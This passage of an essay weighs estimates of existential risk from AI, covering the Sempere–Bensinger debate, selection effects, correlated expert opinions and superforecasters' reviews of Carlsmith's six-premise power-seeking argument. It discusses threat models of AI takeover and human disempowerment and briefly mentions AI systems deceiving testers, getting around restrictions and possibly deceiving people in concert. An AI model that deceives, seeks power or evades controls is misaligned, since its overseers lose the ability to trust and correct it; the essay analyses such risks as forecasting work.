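Whether the other figure is 0.1% or 5% matters little to someone who gives the model even odds, but it almost entirely determines the answer for someone who barely trusts the model.

The calculation also shows that model uncertainty can't explain all of Sempere's skepticism. If the risk is 5% when the 80% model is wrong, he would have to give that model only about a one in fifteen chance of being right to end up at 10%. Doubting the model can easily bring the estimate down from 80% to 40%, but going much lower requires believing that the model is probably wrong and that the world is fairly safe if it is.

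The same reasoning raises very low estimates. If a model gives 0.4%, you have 50% confidence in it, and you would otherwise estimate 5%, your estimate should be 2.7%. Sempere accepted part of this when he wrote that unknown unknowns should push a high probability back towards 50%. He thought unknown unknowns mostly delay AGI, for example through a pandemic or a war that disrupts the supply of computer chips.

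One commenter thought that people's starting points explained much of the disagreement. An optimist may start from the fact that important new technologies usually work as intended, while a pessimist may start from the fact that developers have seldom foreseen the long-term effects of their inventions, as with social media, and that nobody has ever really controlled technological progress. Someone else objected that two people who know a great deal about AI should have converged by now, whatever they started from, and that talk of different starting points gives people an excuse not to find out why they disagree.

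A commenter who worked at 80,000 Hours found the arguments of people with high estimates fairly persuasive, but already discounted them because of worries like Sempere's and ended up with an estimate near 5%. They noted that such discounting could give those people a reason to exaggerate, though someone else saw no sign that this was happening.

Another reader suspected that people often said 5% to mean "can't rule it out". The factors involved are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so this reader expected some people to say one in a thousand or one in a million, and asked why so few did. I think this is a fair challenge to anyone who picks 5% without giving a reason, but someone who picks a small figure like 0.1% also needs a reason to be that confident.

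Sempere suggested several ways for Samotsvety to break the question down:

- Will AGI be a big deal? If it is, will it lead to problems? Will those problems be existential?
- Will AI keep advancing? Will this lead to social problems, then to a great catastrophe, and then to extinction?
- Are "we" right about AGI? Does that imply that AGI will be dangerous, and will it lead to extinction?
- What probability does a given model produce? Are its concepts robust enough to support a chain of inferences? If they aren't, how likely is an existential catastrophe?

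A longer version of the last breakdown also includes the questions of whether the model is roughly correct and whether its hidden assumptions will hold. The last breakdown and this longer version are the most useful, because they account for the possibility that the model fails. If a forecaster only multiplies the steps in any of the other three, catastrophes that don't follow those steps get no probability. The second breakdown, for instance, then leaves out a sudden AI takeover with no social problems beforehand.

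### Calling 80% "just incorrect"

Sempere wrote that giving AI catastrophe within our lifetimes a probability of 70%, 80% or more was "probably just incorrect, insofar as a probability can be incorrect". He mentioned meeting someone who had scored badly on a calibration test but put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%.

Bensinger considered this overconfident, because Sempere was saying that almost certainly nobody had the evidence for such an estimate, not just that he lacked it himself. To rebut this claim, Bensinger thought he needed only to show that a reasonable person could hold his estimate, not to prove it. He began by citing essays on computer security to argue that it is very hard to get extremely novel software right on the first try.

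Another commenter pointed out that this was an argument about software in general, and asked why it didn't imply that PowerPoint would kill everyone. Bensinger replied that he was also assuming that general intelligence is very powerful, that people can automate it, and that it won't be friendly by default. The discussion also brought out that the argument seems to need a big jump just before AGI. If AGI is only a small step beyond systems that people already understand, developers don't have to get something extremely novel right the first time. A commenter noted that many AI safety researchers don't expect such a jump. Bensinger did expect one, and thought that many abilities would suddenly emerge together. He would have been quite surprised if all the core ideas behind the first AGI were more than six years old.

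This was probably the most useful part of the exchange, because it turned a dispute about an 80% estimate into a question about how AI would develop. It didn't settle whether Sempere had overreached, though. His arguments about concepts give him good reason not to estimate 80% himself, but they don't show that someone who had examined the concepts and found them sound would be wrong to do so.

Sempere eventually complained that Bensinger had a self-consistent worldview and kept answering from inside it, without connecting his answers to anything Sempere already believed. Bensinger agreed: "I don't know your worldview, so I'm mostly just reporting my thoughts on stuff". Bensinger had treated Sempere as someone who disagreed with him and hadn't accused him of failing to understand the case for doom. Yet neither seems to have changed the other's mind much. Sempere had worried in the post that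 he might have made himself unable to learn from other people's arguments about AI. He thought he could still learn by trying new AI systems himself, and by making predictions and seeing which ways of thinking best predicted progress.

He also looked for criticism on The Motte, a discussion forum. In a short note there, *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he invited readers to tell him that he was "the crazy one".

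### Which expectations have met a test

Sempere had written that he would rather aim to "safeguard humanity through the 21st century" than focus on AGI alone, and his later work fits this. According to the Longterm Wiki, he leads Sentinel, which started in 2024. It uses AI to filter millions of news items a week, and skilled forecasters assess the results for signs of a global catastrophe. He doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of the probability of doom.

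His doubts about timing have held up least well. In January 2023 he didn't think AGI was particularly likely to arrive soon, and he put the chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070 at 40%. AI agents now plan and carry out long software projects on their own, and Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at practically everything is in the mid-2030s. Advanced power-seeking AI may still not be feasible by 2070, but 40% looks too low.

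This also matters for his 10% estimate of doom. If doom requires such systems, dividing 10% by 40% gives roughly a 25% chance of doom once they are feasible. Keeping that 25% but raising the 40% to 90% would give 22.5%, more than double his estimate. Sempere might not accept this, since he could also have become more optimistic about what happens after such systems arrive.

He has done better on the idea that dangers would first appear in limited form. Developers have caught AI systems deceiving testers and getting around restrictions, so far without a catastrophe. People have also adapted to AI fairly easily so far, though current systems are still weaker than those Bensinger was worried about. But the deception incidents count against part of Sempere's discount for old concepts, because deception was one of the concerns he thought might not carry over to deep learning.

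Some of Bensinger's expectations haven't held up well either. He didn't expect developers to reach AGI just by giving GPT-style models more computing power and data. Descendants of those models, with better training methods, have since become much more capable, mostly through quick successive improvements rather than one sudden jump. He was talking about AGI itself, so he could still be right.

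## Selection effects and shared reasoning as grounds for discounting high estimates

In a 2023 post, Nuño Sempere questioned the concepts used in arguments for AI catastrophe, but much of the rest of the post concerned the people who make those arguments and how everyone else comes to hear them. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, and that no community had put as much effort into looking for counterarguments. This imbalance would be a reason to distrust high estimates even if the concepts were sound.

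Three problems can distort these estimates, and each needs a different remedy. People may search harder for arguments on one side and so find more of them. People who think the case for AI catastrophe is silly may leave the discussion, so that nearly everyone who has studied the case agrees with it. People who often talk to each other may share mistakes, so that twenty of their estimates contain much less information than twenty independent ones would. Sempere also linked to a blog post on this topic by the economist Philip Trammell.

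### Searching harder on one side

Suppose there are ten good arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe and ten against, all equally strong. Each argument for it multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5. Someone who knew all twenty would end up exactly where they started. But suppose that people have so far found nine of the arguments for and only three of the arguments against. A reader who simply adds up what has been published will multiply the odds by:

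1.5⁹ / 1.5³ = 1.5⁶ ≈ 11

That raises a reader's estimate from 10% to 56%, or from 50% to 92%, when the full set of arguments gives no reason to change it. This happens even though nobody has lied to the reader and each argument is as strong as it looks.

Debating skeptics one at a time can have a similar effect. Sempere had heard some of the people most worried about AI say that every newcomer had their own reason for rejecting the case, so they could persuade each one, but only by talking to them individually. As an illustration, the case for doom might multiply the odds by 3, while ten newcomers each bring a different objection that still divides the odds by 1.2 after the best available rebuttal. Starting from even odds, each newcomer ends at 2.5 to 1, or 71%. Someone who considered all ten objections together would end at 3 / 1.2¹⁰ = 0.48 to 1, or 33%. The objections only combine this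 way if they are really different and each remains partly valid after its rebuttal.

In his reply to Sempere, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that none of this mattered much, because the field was old and people had already argued both sides at length. He wrote that one side searching ten times as hard matters far less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He also suspected that more effort had gone into arguments against, though it was shallower, such as people trying to win an argument at the water cooler or write an opinion piece.

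He is right if the stock of arguments is fixed, but it changes. With a fixed stock of ten arguments on each side, early searching might find six for one side and one for the other, which would mislead the reader by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 8. Much later, the counts might be ten and nine, and the factor would be only 1.5. But when deep learning replaced the older pictures of AI, it made some arguments obsolete and created new ones, and in January 2023 people had been arguing about large language models for only a few years. People who put in little effort also tend to find the same few objections.

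There had been some deeper efforts, though, including inside effective altruism. Garfinkel (2018) argued for measured skepticism in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at one of the movement's own conferences. Two years later he went through the classic arguments at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). *Against Doom and Pause AI* is now available as an annotated reading list for the other side. Its compiler sees no merit in the number of arguments alone, and tried to include only pieces that overlap very little. Opposing arguments are therefore easier to find than Sempere's post suggests, though these are still a few people's spare-time efforts and not a research programme.

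### People who lose interest

Samotsvety's members had discussed selection effects among themselves, and Sempere quoted parts of the conversation without naming the speakers. One member guessed that most Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists have a "genuine sense of dialectical superiority" because they can answer all the common objections, while their opponents haven't heard the objections to their own view. Christianity has many more full-time apologists than full-time critics, so even a fair-minded person who comes across the subject will find that the apologists seem to be winning.

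Another example was Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of the existence of God. The speaker needed some time to understand the proofs, and then to understand why they fail. According to the speaker, Aquinas meant them to reassure Dominican priests who had doubts, and they worked at the time because the subject is so hard to grasp.

The comparison to apologetics also applies to who stays in the field. People who hear the case for AI risk and immediately think the chance is at most one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as dissidents among people who disagree. The Samotsvety member worried most about sensible people "bouncing off" in this way: neuroscientists who think that making networks bigger won't produce the relevant abilities, machine learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy people who expect things to be basically safe by default. If asked for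 reasons on the spot, they would probably give weak ones, and AI safety researchers would have good answers. If they had to work on their case for years, it might be much more competitive.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. A thousand people hear the case, and 100 find it plausible. Half of those 100 go on to study it properly, but only 2% of the other 900 do.

- People who studied it and find it plausible: 50
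- People who studied it and don't: 18

So 74% of the people who studied the arguments accept them, compared with 10% of those who heard them, even though studying them changed no one's mind.

Philosophers have had the same dispute about God. Most philosophers lean towards atheism, but 69.5% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, according to the blog post *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, which treats these specialists as the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments in the greatest depth. When an earlier survey found a similar majority, philosophers argued about whether dissenters should become less confident and non-experts should defer. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012) describes the main reply, which was that believers choose to enter the field and then judge its arguments in light of what they already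 believe. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (de Cruz, 2018) offers some support for this reply, citing studies which found that theists react more favourably to arguments for God's existence, and atheists to arguments against it.

Anyone who is unmoved by that 69.5% but impressed that AI safety researchers agree about AI risk needs to explain why they treat the two cases differently. Bensinger argued that effective altruists and rationalists (a neighbouring community devoted to better reasoning) are more inclined than Christian apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments. That may well be true, but theist philosophers could say the same about themselves, and Bensinger offered no way to measure it.

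However, people also sort themselves in this way when the majority is right. Creationists seldom become evolutionary biologists, for example, even though the biologists are right about evolution. The Samotsvety member who compared AI risk with apologetics made the same point, having once used the large collections of ready-made replies to creationists. Self-sorting weakens only the argument that "actually looking at the merits clearly favours my team", since members of nearly every team have that experience. The member thought it more informative to ask whether people drift towards one side as they learn more, and whether one side's supporters seem to reason better in general. A further test would be to follow people from the day they first hear the case, including those who would rather do something else. Paying skeptics to read the arguments comes fairly close to this, although somebody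 still has to choose the skeptics.

Doubters who stay in the movement can also go unnoticed. One reader thanked Sempere because they shared many of his uncertainties but had "often just assumed I'm missing some important object-level knowledge". Others might have explained this reader's skepticism the same way. If many doubters assume this and keep quiet, the rest of the movement will underestimate how much doubt there is.

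People who accept the case for AI risk can misunderstand it too. The orthogonality thesis, a common part of that case, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. It shows at most that a superintelligent AI with terrible goals is possible. Another commenter had the impression that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists thought it showed such an AI was extremely likely, and had heard this claim from a careers advisor at 80,000 Hours. This is only an impression, and the range is very wide. But people who agree with a conclusion seldom have to explain how they reached it, so this kind of mistake is easy to miss.

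### Moving to California

Sempere noticed that people often raised their estimates of AI risk after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives. He took this as a sign of social pressure. He suspected that the community's leaders treated high estimates and short timelines as the rational view, which gave newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded. He also argued that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt unusual beliefs, whether or not they are true.

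Sempere's evidence is anecdotal. He didn't say how many people had moved or how far their estimates had changed, and the pattern could arise without bias. People who move to the Bay Area to work on AI meet colleagues who know a lot about it, and many were probably getting more worried before they moved. The best numbers available, the lower takeover estimates of the five Samotsvety members who hadn't been highly engaged effective altruists, are also hard to interpret. The difference may arise because the movement raises people's estimates or because people who are already worried join it.

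Bensinger agreed that there was some social pressure, but thought the rest of society applied more in the opposite direction. The idea of AIs rising up and killing everyone just sounded weird to him. He said that having time to think it through and peers to discuss it with had made him better able to weigh the arguments. He added that if someone else felt pressured to accept AI risk, he would by default assume they were right about their own experience. One reply was that people in effective altruism might have learned to resist ordinary social pressure but still be vulnerable to pressure about AI, because that pressure comes from their own community.

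Sempere's strongest feelings came from ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that he had taken part in. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills at workshops, organised the camp until 2019. Sempere quoted a co-founder who had left CFAR and who alleged that it had a mostly hidden aim of making participants scared about AI risk and possibly recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. Bensinger said he had heard conflicting stories, found the account unfortunately realistic, and wanted to hear from other early staff. Neither of the two CFAR workshops he had attended had seemed dishonest to him. An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had since separated from CFAR and tried to fix such problems. Sempere said his experience had lowered his own estimate, but he didn't necessarily expect this to carry over to other people. It probably shouldn't carry over very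 far, since someone who first heard the arguments from a book, for example, has no reason to lower their estimate because of a camp they never attended.

### Twenty estimates that count as two

If twenty researchers all put the chance of catastrophe near 40%, the strength of that evidence depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of fully independent estimates that would be equally informative. Suppose each of n estimates has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation r.

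1. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv, divided by n². This comes to v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.
2. The average of m independent estimates would have variance v / m.
3. The two are equal when m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 20 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, m is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Here are some other cases:

| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
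|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The bottom row is 1/r, which no number of extra people can exceed. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same formula and ceiling from a model in which experts report probabilities. For example, two well-calibrated experts might answer 70% and 80% on a question that looked fifty-fifty beforehand. If their evidence is independent, the combined estimate should be 90%, higher than either answer. If the correlation between them is 0.95, they are mostly repeating each other, and Kahn's formula gives 76%. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly.

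People may agree because they are all right, so their agreement is a problem only if their errors are correlated. Cooke and Kallen describe a simple way to check for this when the true values are known. Each expert gets 1 for an estimate above the true value and −1 for an estimate below it, and the method then tests whether the experts' scores are correlated. In one panel, all the experts were positively dependent, meaning they tended to err in the same direction.

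Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. There are reasons to think the real figure is well above zero, since the people concerned have read the same few books and reports, and many of them work or live together. But their answers also vary widely, from 5% to 95% in the survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which wouldn't happen if they had simply copied each other. A shared mistake could still have pushed all their answers up or down.

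A dispute in the comments on Sempere's post shows how a belief can spread among people who trust each other. 80,000 Hours had written in a career review that "many experts now think" current methods could plausibly lead to transformative AI. A commenter who had reviewed a draft complained that "now" implied, without a source, that the number of such experts was growing. According to this commenter, one of the main people behind Anthropic had insisted on keeping the point, and the review's writer had trusted that person's knowledge of the field. The writer replied that he had spoken to many more people than that, and that he thought talking to people in a field was the best way for an outsider to learn what they believe. But he accepted that his choice of people might have introduced selection bias. Another commenter said that surveys of published machine learning researchers in 2016, 2019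 and 2022 had given roughly similar dates for AGI, while effective altruists had become much more focused on early dates. The writer thought the surveys were too noisy to rule out a change.

The critic thought the person from Anthropic was probably right, and progress since then has made early dates look even more plausible. But the critic objected that later readers could mistake the sentence for independent confirmation of what people at the AI companies were saying.

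One partial remedy is for forecasters to publish two estimates, the one they act on and the one they would give if they ignored other people's opinions. Otherwise each forecaster moves towards the others before answering, and readers count the same opinion many times. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum post about when advanced AI will arrive, distinguished these two estimates and expected them to differ only slightly.

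### Who gets paid to worry

When Bensinger played down selection effects, Sempere pointed out that Bensinger's job title at MIRI was "Research Communications", and that there was no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paying anyone to say he was wrong. Bensinger answered with a long list of reasons to worry less about AGI that he had once written. Another commenter liked the list but didn't think it was much of a rebuttal, because it was only one post and MIRI had published far more about the dangers.

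Bensinger objected to counting posts in this way. He argued that people who think the risk is extremely high should explain why, and will naturally give more arguments for it than against it. A reader who then suspects them of hiding reasons for hope, but who would also doubt their sincerity if they gave as many reasons for hope as for doom, has "no possible way" to take a high estimate seriously. Bensinger thought a skeptic needed to explain why the people making the arguments would be biased.

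Bensinger argued that the obvious account doesn't fit MIRI. MIRI began with the aim of reaching AGI as fast as possible. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided within a few years that AGI was dangerous, though the technological optimists around him didn't want to hear it. MIRI's first big donor, Peter Thiel, had liked its optimism and stopped giving money when he found it too gloomy. Bensinger didn't believe that MIRI had more money than it would have had as an optimistic organisation.

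He also considered incentives elsewhere. Machine learning researchers, who vastly outnumber people working on existential risk and are the experts most people would trust, have career reasons to say their work is safe. Academics want to sound respectable, and it is hard to publish on AI doom in leading journals. He thought the early effective altruists also had reasons to avoid the subject, because it sounded crankish and working on it did nothing to fight malaria. On balance, he guessed that intellectuals produced somewhat more arguments against AI risk than they would on the merits alone. One commenter thought academic incentives pushed the other way, because academics can make a name for themselves by finding things that could go wrong with a new technology and calling for more research.

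Sempere replied that he had never accused anyone of avoiding or hiding the truth. Medieval authors could write many proofs of God without conspiring, and the collection could be lopsided even if each of them was sincere.

MIRI's history is good evidence against the idea that its founder adopted his view for money, but it shows little about the people who joined later, when everyone knew what MIRI stood for. Bensinger's point about machine learning researchers is weaker than it looks, because he also said that many of them avoid discussing AGI risk in order to seem respectable, and people who keep quiet aren't searching for arguments. One commenter thought effective altruists took far too little notice of the thousands of engineers who aren't worried. Their lack of worry is some evidence that there is less to worry about, but they haven't given readers a detailed case to compare with MIRI's.

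Bensinger thought that by 2023 the safest thing to say within effective altruism was that AI doom had a medium-sized probability, high enough to take the subject seriously but lower than MIRI's estimate. Sempere's estimate of about 10% and the popular 5% both fit that description. If approval from an author's friends is a reason to discount an 80% estimate, it may also be a reason to discount these lower ones.

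### How large a discount

Sempere thought he had to take the filtering into account. He would still respond to experiments, mathematical proof or very compelling arguments, but much less to weak or fuzzy arguments. He could also listen to people he trusted for independent reasons. He could believe that people with high estimates were sincere without feeling obliged to agree with them.

He gave Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism as an example of a belief that no selection effect threatens, because the experimental evidence is overwhelming. A commenter pointed out that nobody can run the experiment for extinction by AI, and asked whether people commonly accept any risk as real without having seen it happen. One suggestion was widespread annihilation in a nuclear war. This has never happened, but people know that the bombs work and can imagine somebody dropping them on the largest cities in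 order. The case for AI catastrophe can also be checked in pieces. For instance, researchers can test whether trained AI systems deceive people when doing so helps the systems.

Readers can also escape Bensinger's trap by deciding beforehand how good a case they would expect a determined community to produce if the danger weren't real. In the example with ten arguments on each side, a reader who expected to find nine arguments for doom and three against, and finds exactly that, should not change their estimate. Ten good arguments for doom should raise it, and only five should lower it, because a community that had searched for years should have found more. Knowing what to expect is hard, and neither Sempere nor Bensinger offered a figure.

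Shared reasoning justifies a discount that one can at least calculate. Suppose you have studied the public arguments and put the risk at 5%, and twenty researchers who have read the same arguments say 40%. You think each of them is as reliable as you are. Averaging the logarithms of everyone's odds gives:

- 37% if all twenty are independent
- 22% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so that they count as about two people
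- 16% if they are all repeating one person

So even counting the entire community as a single voice should more than triple your estimate. To stay at 5%, you would have to think their opinion is worth nothing, and the apologetics comparison doesn't show that. If you read one of their arguments and can't find a flaw in it, the fact that its author lives in Berkeley doesn't refute it.

The 80,000 Hours employee with an estimate near 5% had worked in roughly this way, and called it deferring "at a discount". The employee also commented that Sempere's post gave people like them little reason to go lower, because they had already allowed for the problem. If a 40% estimate has been cut to 5% in this way and someone else applies the same eightfold cut again, they will end up at about 0.6% by correcting twice for one bias.

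The same commenter's worry about exaggeration follows from arithmetic. If your audience halves every number it hears, you have to say 60% to convince them of the 30% you believe. Once they notice and start dividing by four, you would have to say 120%, which is impossible as a probability. But Bensinger, who was not a neutral witness, thought MIRI had more often understated how worried it was, the opposite of what this incentive would produce. People would have less reason to exaggerate if audiences discounted estimates based on how they were reached rather than only on how high they were.

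### Forecasters have a circle too

All of these arguments also apply to forecasters. Skilled forecasters read much the same news and learned many of the same habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before. They earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within about a year, where expecting little change is often right. If that habit is a mistake for AI, they will tend to make the same mistake. People who find the usual talk about superintelligence exciting may also be less likely to take up forecasting things like oil prices.

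Their platforms can add to the problem. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people can see each other's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the crowd can become less accurate. Forecasters on public sites usually can see each other's predictions, and Samotsvety's members discussed a single report together for weeks. Discussion also lets people correct each other's errors, and Tetlock's superforecasters did well while working in teams. But if the errors of a hundred superforecasters on AI have a correlation of 0.5, the group is worth only about two independent forecasters, so its size alone is not a reason to favor its estimate over that of twenty AI safety researchers.

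Forecasters do have records of accuracy, though on other subjects, and few of them have built a career or a circle of friends around a particular estimate of AI risk. Their mistakes are also likely to differ from those of AI safety researchers, which makes their opinions valuable whichever group is closer to the truth. If you have already heard from twenty researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, a twenty-first from the same circle raises the effective number of opinions from 1.905 to 1.909. An equally reliable forecaster whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 2.9. By the same arithmetic, a superforecaster who has only talked to other superforecasters would learn more from one AI safety researcher than from another colleague.

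## Superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's six-premise argument

Sempere and Bensinger mostly argued about AI risk as a whole, which makes it hard to see where they disagreed. Joe Carlsmith's argument makes disagreements easier to locate because it divides the risk into six premises, and anyone can assign a probability to each. A group of superforecasters did this for Good Judgment in 2022 and 2023. Carlsmith (2023) compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

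Here are the premises in plain words. Each assumes the earlier ones are true, and all concern the period up to 2070.

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to use.
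4. High-impact failures: some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

APS systems are the capable, planning, strategically aware AI systems that Samotsvety also made forecasts about. To count as capable, a system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.

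The superforecasters answered twice, once alone and once after discussion. These are their medians:

| Premise | Carlsmith's original report | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
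| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's, even though they gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than he did. Multiplying the probabilities for those premises gives 42% for the superforecasters in May 2023 and 21% for Carlsmith. Combining their answers for the first three premises with his for the last three gives 10%, double his original estimate.

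The gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' comes entirely from the last three premises, especially disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. That premise assumes that misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The superforecasters thought there was about a 5% chance that people would then permanently lose control.

So their low total doesn't come from thinking that powerful AI is far away or that alignment is easy. An automatically generated summary under the EA Forum version of Carlsmith's post wrongly stated that they had rated alignment difficulty lower than he did, and a reader corrected it.

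### How Good Judgment collected the forecasts

The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. It paid Good Judgment $231,000 for the reviews and for forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith at the time, and the superforecasters' estimate was well below his.

In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, working in isolation, filled in almost the same survey as twelve earlier reviewers of the report, several of whom were philosophers or AI safety researchers. Good Judgment classed ten of the superforecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Seventeen let Good Judgment publish their reviews, and the four who declined were all AI experts.

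Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team and challenge each other. Some who hadn't written reviews added forecasts too. All the forecasters could update in May 2023, and the final figures are the medians of their last forecasts.

The superforecasters' overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1% after the discussion, as one would expect if it had been low because they knew too little. But their estimates for each of the last three premises moved further from Carlsmith's, so the discussion widened the most important disagreement. The comparison is imperfect because the group had changed and both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds.

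Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to have made the superforecasters more worried either. In the first round, the median overall answer was about 0.15% among the AI experts and 0.35% among the non-experts who gave a usable number. These groups were tiny and their members disagreed enormously, so the difference means little. The AI experts also may not have known much about AI safety. Still, if superforecasters gave low numbers only because they didn't understand the technology, the experts among them should have given higher ones.

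### Where 0.2%, 1% and 6% come from

Multiplying the superforecasters' median forecasts for the six premises in May 2023 gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, while the group's overall answer was 1%. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 through losing control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070.

The first two figures can differ even if nobody has made a mistake, because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of people's products. Suppose three forecasters consider an event with two steps:

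- the first gives 5% and 100%, so 5% overall
- the second gives 100% and 5%, so 5% overall
- the third gives 5% and 5%, so 0.25% overall

The median for each step is 5%, and multiplying those medians gives 0.25%. But the median of the overall answers is 5%, twenty times higher. The product can also be the larger number. In September 2022, the superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median overall answer.

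The 6% is higher partly because it assumes AGI arrives by 2070 and allows 130 more years for a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives a 2.4% chance of a catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070, which is compatible with 1% by 2070.

More strangely, the superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%. An APS system can be narrower than an AGI, since it only needs to beat the best humans at some powerful set of tasks. Carlsmith accepted that both answers could be right but wasn't sure the definitions justified such a large gap.

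In answer to a similar question, Samotsvety had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 38%, given AGI by 2070, compared with the superforecasters' 6%. Both groups had excellent forecasting records and had studied Carlsmith's report, so a good record alone doesn't lead forecasters to a low estimate.

### Some of the individual answers

Carlsmith also published each superforecaster's first-round answers, with the names removed. Their overall estimates ranged from 0% to 15%, and they disagreed about quite different premises.

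One AI expert, listed as number 8, gave only 35% to APS systems being feasible by 2070, but 100% to both incentives and alignment difficulty, the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones if such systems were feasible. The expert then gave a chance of one in 100,000 that any of the systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. With 1% for disempowerment and 50% for catastrophe, the total came to 0.000002%. Nearly all of this optimism comes from the one-in-100,000 estimate. Expecting people to test dangerous systems thoroughly, or refuse to use them, could justify a low number, but it's hard to see what could justify one that low when companies already sell software they don't fully understand.

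Superforecaster 6, a non-expert, was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about nearly everything. They gave 85% to timelines, 95% to incentives, 100% to alignment difficulty and 100% to high-impact failures. But they gave disempowerment 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure, and their overall estimate was 12%.

AI expert number 9 gave the highest overall figure, 15%, after answering 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10% for the six premises, which multiply to 0.4%. Another AI expert gave 5% overall, though their steps multiply to 0.007%. Both overall figures match the expert's own figure for disempowerment. The experts may have thought that multiplying the steps gave far too low a number, or they may have forgotten that the disempowerment figure was already conditional on the four earlier premises.

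The superforecasters were split on the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Nine gave it 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less, including one who gave it 0.1%. Some of those who gave low answers may have misread the premise as a claim that everyone would die, which would justify giving their forecasts less weight. But a person can also understand the premise and reject it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the earlier reviewers, gave it 50% because he thought that the AI systems in charge might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

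Aschenbrenner's review also makes a clear case for the superforecasters' low answer on disempowerment. He put the overall risk at 0.5%, mainly because he expected people to correct problems fairly easily. He argued that a misaligned system would appear in a world full of other advanced AI systems, which people could use to contain it if it started to cause havoc. He compared this with human society, which he saw as a collection of depraved individuals and nations that keep each other in check. His argument is weaker if the other systems are also misaligned and have reason to cooperate. He said correlated deception, in which many systems deceive people at once, was one thing that could change his mind.

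Ben Garfinkel, who had questioned the classic arguments for AI risk in talks and interviews, arrived at 0.4% for different reasons. In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argued that a planning system may be able to represent an action such as murdering someone, and correctly predict that this would stop the person from switching it off, without choosing to do it. He thought that developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he gave the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of only 15%.

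The twelve earlier reviewers gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Carlsmith's 5% was therefore already above their median before any superforecaster saw the report.

### Multiplying too many steps

Some critics think that a six-premise argument will produce too low a probability even when sensible people use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Critics often cite a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%, but he won the nomination the following year.

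Forgetting that the steps are correlated can lead to a wrong estimate. Suppose you think the world is equally likely to be careless or careful with AI. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one.

1. For any single step considered alone, the right answer is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.
2. Someone who multiplies six answers of 50% gets 0.5⁶ = 1.6%.
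3. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%.

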